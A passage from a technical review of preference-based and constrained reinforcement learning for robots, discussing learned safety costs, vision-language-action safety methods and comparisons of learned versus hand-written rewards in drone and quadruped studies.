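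Papadimitriou and Brown tested this on a simulated point that had to avoid two regions with true penalties of 10 and 100, and on a simulated arm with penalties of 20 and 100. On the point task, the method identified both forbidden regions without margins, and adding margins significantly improved its penalty estimates. In two other tests, simulated robots had to stop before a hidden line. With 100 good and 100 bad attempts, the method's typical error in the line's position was about 0.3 on one robot and 0.4 on the other. A method that learned from 200 good attempts, some of which crossed the line, had errors of 8 and 10. That method had no attempts marked as bad, which probably explains much of the difference.

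The attempts came from trained policies, and the paper describes no human labelers. The method also goes back to a single reward with penalties, so it estimates how serious each violation is but doesn't limit how often it may happen.

### Learning from safe/unsafe labels alone

RLSF uses safety labels instead of comparisons and assumes that the limit is known. A labeler marks an episode, or a segment of one, as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. Every step gets the label of its episode or segment, and the model learns to give a step a cost of 1 if it appears more often in unsafe episodes than in safe ones, and 0 otherwise.

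RLSF overestimates costs because it counts a step as unsafe if the step appears more often in unsafe episodes than in safe ones. Suppose driving down the middle of the road appears 30 times in unsafe episodes and 20 times in safe ones. The model counts it as unsafe, although it did no harm. With enough consistent labels, the model can't count an unsafe step as safe, because a truly unsafe step never appears in a safe episode.

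Chirra and colleagues tested seven tasks with a rule that the robot should never break, such as a speed limit or a boundary. A program gave one label per episode. The table shows six of these tasks. The violation rate is the share of steps that break the rule, and the last column gives the average return as a share of the best run with a known cost:

| Task | Labeled episodes | Violations, learned cost | Violations, known cost | Return |
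|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 1.90% | 0.40% | 80% |
| Car Circle | 1,063 | 0.54% | 0.84% | 65% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 647 | 0.01% | 3.91% | 71% |
| HalfCheetah | 4,113 | 0.06% | 0.42% | 76% |
| Hopper | 1,925 | 0.29% | 0.19% | 83% |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 0.05% | 0.16% | 94% |

Violations were rare, but the policies lost 6% to 35% of the return. On four tasks with obstacles, contact was too brief for labels on whole episodes to be useful, so the program labeled every step. This took 3.4 to 7.9 million labels per task, far more than people could give.

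A cost learned with one robot can be used to train another. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost with a simple point-shaped robot and used it to train a simulated four-legged one. On the Circle task, the four-legged robot violated the safety constraint in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when it trained on the true cost, but its return was about a quarter lower.

TraCeS, the method from Low and colleagues, does not need to be given the cost or the limit. It predicts the probability that an attempt is still acceptable as a product of one factor per step. If the factors are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.99, the probability is 0.49, and the middle step is the likely violation because its factor is lowest. The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor, so these three steps have costs of 0.01, 0.69 and 0.01. The engineer chooses what share of attempts must be acceptable, and a share of 90% gives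 a limit of $-\log 0.9 = 0.105$. The share is easier to choose than a limit in the units of an unknown cost.

On 12 simulated tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25, TraCeS kept average cost under the limit on all 12, using about 2,600 to 8,800 labeled trajectories per task. A simpler network exceeded the limit on seven. TraCeS also kept average cost under the limit on all 12 tasks with 1,000 labels, though some individual runs probably exceeded it, since the standard deviation reached 18. Choosing the 1,000 trajectories at random instead of by the model's uncertainty put average cost over the limit on two tasks.

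Low and colleagues also ran a small test with a human labeler, who marked whether a simulated cheetah fell within 150 steps. With 100 labels per run, TraCeS kept the cheetah upright more often than RLSF or the simpler network. The test had no task reward, so it doesn't show how the method balances safety against speed.

### Constraints for large robot models

SafeVLA applies the constrained formulation to vision-language-action models. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes it as maximizing task return while keeping each of several costs within its own limit. The costs come from *safety predicates*, which are explicit tests for unsafe events, and training deliberately provokes unsafe behavior. SafeVLA relies on designed rules rather than the comparisons PbCRL uses.

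Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, argue that training with a multiplier often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Their method pursues the task while the robot can still stay safe, and switches to recovery near unsafe states. A vision-language model scores safety against a written rubric, so nobody has to label costs by hand. On five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, they report an average safety cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's and a task success rate 13 percentage points higher. The safety scores may contain the same systematic errors as a vision-language model's preference labels.

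*VLSA* (2025) instead objects that retraining a large model is expensive and usually makes safety a soft goal. It leaves the model unchanged and adds a layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot runs, but someone still has to specify those constraints. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) learns constraints from a person's corrections to the robot's motion, so it needs neither comparisons nor hand-written rules.

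### Where the unsafe examples come from

A cost model must be trained on examples of unsafe behavior to identify it. In PbCRL's experiments, 18,000 of the 20,000 queries used recordings from an agent trained on the true cost. Such recordings wouldn't exist for a new task.

Chirra and colleagues describe an asymmetry in collecting examples during training. If the model overestimates the cost of a harmless action, the policy avoids it and never collects the labels that would correct the mistake. The policy does try a dangerous action whose cost the model underestimates, but the resulting labels correct the model only after the harm is done. Pessimistic offline learning avoids new dangers by keeping the policy close to the recorded behavior, which helps only if that behavior was safe.

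Researchers usually let collisions happen in simulation rather than on a real robot. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model inside a video world model, which predicts progress and collision risk for actions the robot never carries out. The policy is not penalized for collisions that the world model fails to predict, so it can learn to cause them.

The robot experiments with PbCRL, RLSF, TraCeS and preference margins all ran in simulation, and only the falling-cheetah test used human labels. These experiments provide no direct evidence that a limit learned from people's judgments would hold on a physical robot.

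## Learned rewards against hand-written rewards on real robots

An engineer who wants a new behavior from a robot can write a reward by hand or learn one from comparisons. Most experiments in this field can't show which works better, because a program labels the comparisons using the hand-written reward, and researchers then score the finished policy with that same reward. Under this setup, a learned reward can usually do no better than match the hand-written one. It occasionally does beat it, as Christiano and colleagues' did with 1,400 labels, but only by making the same goal easier to learn. If the hand-written reward leaves out something people care about, the learned reward leaves it out too and the score doesn't drop, so Lee and colleagues' walker, which walked on one leg, would still get a full score.

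### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of learned and hand-written rewards needs a measure independent of both. If the task has a checkable outcome, such as a plug in its socket, the success rate is enough. If people care about how the robot moves, viewers have to judge the motion. These viewers must not have written the reward or answered the preference comparisons, and they must not know which policy they are watching.

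The comparison also needs equal human effort on both sides, but researchers rarely record the effort behind a hand-written reward. Eight research groups with papers on autonomous driving told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. The groups trained a policy on a weighted sum of terms, then changed the weights or terms until they liked the behavior. Someone has to watch and judge the policy in every round, so hand-tuning also depends on human preferences, which usually go unrecorded.

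Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, did count the rounds. They asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing game, so that it matched an expert's choices between pairs of clips. Five of them saw only each clip's total reward. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and policies trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a score for how well the reward agreed with the expert. They made 44 adjustments and reached 63%. The score is

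$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y_0$ those that only the person ties. The score runs from −1 to 1.

A decent hand-written reward takes a lot of work, so it proves little when a reward learned from 1,000 labels beats a first draft or loses to a reward that took a week to tune. Time is the simplest common unit for comparing the effort behind the two. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) timed people as they designed rewards for small grid worlds. OpenAI's backflip experiment is a rare robotics example with times for both kinds of reward, but no independent viewers judged the flips.

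### A drone that learns to fly loops

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) compared learned and hand-written rewards on a quadrotor that had to fly continuous vertical loops. Their *shaped reward*, a hand-written reward that guides the learner toward the goal, adds 0.5 times the drone's speed along a target circle, up to a maximum. It subtracts 3 times the drone's distance from the circle's plane, plus small penalties for jerky commands.

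Every policy was trained in simulation with PPO. The learned rewards used 1,000 labels on 1.25-second clips, and the baseline was Preference PPO. The proposed method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), differs from the baseline in its preference formula, its exploration bonus and its treatment of weak networks.

REC trains five reward networks. At each step, it treats the reward as a draw from a normal distribution with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the five predictions. It also treats the steps as independent, so the variances add up over a clip. The predicted preference is then

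$$\hat P[\tau_1 \succ \tau_2] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(\tau_1)-\mu(\tau_2)}{\sqrt{\sigma(\tau_1)^2+\sigma(\tau_2)^2}}\right), \qquad \mu(\tau)=\sum_t \mu_t, \quad \sigma(\tau)^2=\sum_t \sigma_t^2$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Suppose the clips have 50 steps and the first leads by 0.5 in total. If $\sigma_t$ is 0.05 at every step, each clip has a variance of 0.125, the denominator is 0.5, and the prediction is $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. If $\sigma_t$ is 0.1, the prediction falls to 69%. The Bradley–Terry formula gives 62% however much the networks disagree.

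If the networks agree too closely, the formula becomes overconfident. With $\sigma_t = 0.01$, the same lead gives a probability of $\Phi(5)$, and a label that contradicts it has a loss of 15. REC adds a second loss, $(\bar\sigma - 0.05)^2$, to keep the average standard deviation near 0.05. By this calculation, the formula would otherwise turn into a hard rule that the clip with the higher total always wins, not back into Bradley–Terry as Merk and colleagues write.

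The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a network that overrates one step of a loop probably overrates the next. If the errors were perfectly correlated, their sum over a 50-step clip would have a standard deviation of 2.5 instead of 0.35.

REC's exploration bonus is random. The policy trains on $\mu_t + |X_t|$, where $X_t$ is a normal draw with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_t$, so the bonus averages about $0.8\,\sigma_t$. RUNE's bonus starts at $0.05\,\sigma_t$ and shrinks over time. For equal disagreement, REC's bonus is about 16 times as large as RUNE's starting bonus, and its formula has no factor that shrinks over time.

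Before each retraining, REC tests the five networks on the newest labels, which none of them has trained on, and resets the worst one to random weights. This replaces a network that has learned poorly and keeps the five networks' predictions from converging.

The table gives the highest average score that each method reached during training, over three runs with 1,000 synthetic labels. The second column is the DMControl walking task:

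| Training signal | Drone loops | Simulated walker |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 432 ± 191 | 931 ± 12 |
| Preference PPO | 239 ± 158 | 719 ± 9 |
| With the Gaussian loss | 281 ± 187 | 778 ± 66 |
| With the loss and the bonus | 154 ± 174 | 829 ± 56 |
| REC (loss, bonus and resetting) | 382 ± 81 | 815 ± 43 |

On the drone, REC reached 88.4% of the shaped reward's score and Preference PPO reached 55.2%. Scores varied too much across the three runs to establish the size of that gap, since REC's 143-point lead is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The effects of the individual steps are even less certain. Merk and colleagues credit the loss and the bonus with the largest gains, but on the drone the bonus lowered the score by 127 points and resetting raised it by 228.

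### One annotator and a 60.7% match

Both the labels for those comparisons and the scores for the results came from the shaped reward, so the 88.4% can't show whether that reward was any good. Merk and colleagues therefore repeated the REC run with a human annotator, who labeled 1,000 pairs and answered "I can't tell" for another 64, which the program replaced. Training and labeling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The annotator also chose which saved version of the policy to fly.

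The annotator rated 76 of the 1,000 pairs equal. On the other 924, the annotator and the shaped reward picked the same clip 561 times (60.7%), compared with about 50% expected by chance. The agreement score used in the Lunar Lander study would be 0.21 here.

Merk and colleagues conclude that the hand-written reward misses much of what an observer values, such as smoothness, timing and overall impression. They add that the annotator had designed the shaped reward, so inexperience can't explain the mismatch. However, the annotator could still have answered inconsistently.

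If the annotator wanted exactly what the reward measures but guessed on some pairs, a 60.7% match would mean guessing on 79% of them, since guesses match half the time. That is a lot for someone who could also answer "equal" or "I can't tell". In the *DAPPER* experiments, five people compared 105 pairs of clips of a simulated four-legged robot, looking for the posture closer to a reference video. On the most similar pairs, they declined to choose about 60% of the time but were right more than 80% of the time when they did choose. Posture is easier to judge than a second of acrobatics, so the drone annotator may have done worse. Noise still seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

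Some of the mismatches may be near-ties. The shaped reward always ranks one of the pair higher, even if the totals differ by a thousandth, and REC selects some pairs because its networks disagree on them. If the match rate rose to 95% on pairs with a large reward difference, the shaped reward would look much better, but Merk and colleagues give only the overall figure.

Asking the annotator the same questions twice would better separate the explanations. If noise caused every mismatch, the annotator would repeat only 52% of their own answers if the errors were spread evenly, or 61% if they were confined to pairs on which the annotator guessed. An annotator with a steady standard that differs from the reward would repeat nearly all of them. The study did not include this test, and it left agreement between several annotators to future work.

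The annotator may also have missed flaws that the reward correctly penalized. In an earlier version of the study, Merk and colleagues note that viewers can judge the shape of a maneuver but can't see thrust commands or energy use, and that the camera angle affects how good the maneuver looks. The shaped reward puts its largest weight on distance from the plane of the loop, and a camera facing the loop would barely show the drone drifting toward or away from it.

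Merk and colleagues then flew four policies on a real 220-gram quadrotor with no further training. One had learned from the shaped reward, one from Preference PPO, and two from REC, one with synthetic labels and one with human labels. All four flew continuous loops, which shows that such policies transfer to hardware but not which reward is better, since even Preference PPO's policy succeeded. The evidence is long-exposure photographs, without counts of attempts or ratings by outside viewers. Having strangers rate the four flights without knowing which was which would have been close to a fair test.

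They also taught the drone a vertical figure-eight, one loop above the other, for which nobody had written a reward. They used only human labels and kept the same settings. The policy flew the maneuver on the real drone. They see this as a way for non-experts to specify new skills, although the one annotator they describe was an expert.

### Four-legged robots with a mood

Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, asked outsiders to judge the behavior of Pupper, a small four-legged robot meant to look happy, sad, scared, angry or excited. They first trained one policy on a hand-written reward with five adjustable numbers, for speed, body pitch and a choice of three gaits. They could then adapt the robot to a person by finding the right five numbers, without training the policy further.

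Their method, LGPL, runs as follows:

1. The user describes a behavior in words, and GPT-4 proposes four sets of numbers, guided by examples from an expert.
2. The robot carries out each one, and the user ranks the four results.
3. The program treats the ranking as six pairwise comparisons and cuts the clips into shorter segments to get more.
4. It adjusts the five numbers to fit these comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, and the existing policy runs with the result.

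In one study, 11 people rated videos of the five behaviors on a scale of 1 to 7. In another, five people each described two behaviors of their own, such as "playful", ranked the candidates and rated the outcome:

| Method | 11 viewers, set behaviors | 5 users, own behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| LGPL | 5.46 | 5.5 |
| Ranking four random candidates | 4.44 | 4.0 |
| Language model alone | 4.33 | 3.9 |
| Language model, then corrections in words | not tested | 4.2 |
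| Language model ranks its own proposals | 3.90 | not tested |

Users preferred LGPL's behavior to the alternatives about 76% of the time in both studies. In the second study, each person spent about 20 minutes on all the methods combined. Verbal instructions alone did less well, probably because few people can describe a gait precisely, even if they can recognize a better one.

People judged the results here, as a fair test requires, but there was no hand-tuned reward for comparison. Every method chose among rewards that an engineer had already written, and nobody tried setting the five numbers by hand for the same 20 minutes. *DAPPER* also runs a crawling gait on a real ANYmal quadruped, but a program supplied the preferences and no one scored the result. The Franka arm that Hejna and Sadigh taught to reach and push also learned from synthetic labels.

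### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the reward. In *Eureka* (2023), the model writes reward code, a program trains a policy on it in simulation, and the model revises the code based on the results. Its rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 tasks with robot hands. Many of the rewards that beat the human-written ones correlated only weakly with them.

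A single attempt at generating a reward often fails. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports that on 20 dexterous tasks, 21.2% of Eureka's rewards gave no useful learning signal, and policies exploited another 10.4%, earning high reward while failing the task. For URDP, a newer method, the figures were 12.6% and 4.7%. If about 32% of attempts fail independently, four in a row all fail only 1% of the time, so trying several is an easy remedy. But it works only if a program can tell which reward produced the best policy, which requires a success measure. If the goal is a happy walk, a person has to watch the candidates and compare them.

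*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model both to compare trajectories and to write a reward as code for a simulated four-legged robot. GPT-5-mini compares trajectories separately on speed tracking, stability and smoothness, and these comparisons train a reward model with one output for each. The reward is the change in the combined score, $\sigma(s_t)-\sigma(s_{t-1})$. With 500 pairs of trajectories, this learned reward beat the code-written one on all four terrains and roughly matched an expert's ten-term reward.

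Some of that lead comes from the form of the reward. MAPL did much worse without the step-to-step difference, and adding that difference to the code reward often made training stall or become unstable. The claim that MAPL removes task-specific engineering is too strong, since Chen and colleagues set the weights of the three outputs by hand and raised the smoothness weight on stairs and obstacles. The main score was speed tracking, which accounts for only two of the expert reward's ten terms. A policy trained on the expert reward also has to limit torque and collisions, so MAPL could track speed better by doing worse on torque and collisions.

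### Success signals with demonstrations

A robot can also learn from human demonstrations and a reward given only for success, without a shaped reward or preference comparisons. In the experiments in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), a success reward alone mostly failed on tasks with a robot hand. Shaped rewards helped, but the resulting movements often looked unnatural. Adding demonstrations sped up learning, made the policies more robust and let them learn from the success reward.

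HIL-SERL, the method in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds live human corrections to reinforcement learning on a real arm. In tests by Mo and colleagues, it reliably pressed a bell but usually failed to move a sandbag.

This approach needs someone who can do the task by remote control, which for an acrobatic drone means a skilled pilot. A success signal also scores a rough success the same as a graceful one. Torne and colleagues argue that it gives the learning algorithm too little guidance on long tasks, and they got better policies by asking separate questions about each quality than by using success labels.

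### Measurable goals and matters of style

When a program can compute the goal exactly, asking for preferences adds errors. In MAPL's accuracy test, GPT-5-mini picked the trajectory with better speed tracking 88% of the time, while a few lines of code that compare speeds would be right every time. For goals like these, a hand-written reward or a success check is better, and a language model can help write it.

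Comparisons make more sense for goals that people recognize but can't put into numbers, such as a playful walk. In *DAPPER*, engineers write easily stated requirements as constraints, for example that forward speed stay within 0.2 meters per second of the target, and the policy only has to meet them within a margin. Comparisons then determine posture and gait.

The same division would suit the drone. The penalty for jerky commands could stay hand-written, since viewers can't see the commands, while the reward for how the loop looks could be learned from their comparisons. Merk and colleagues didn't test this combination.
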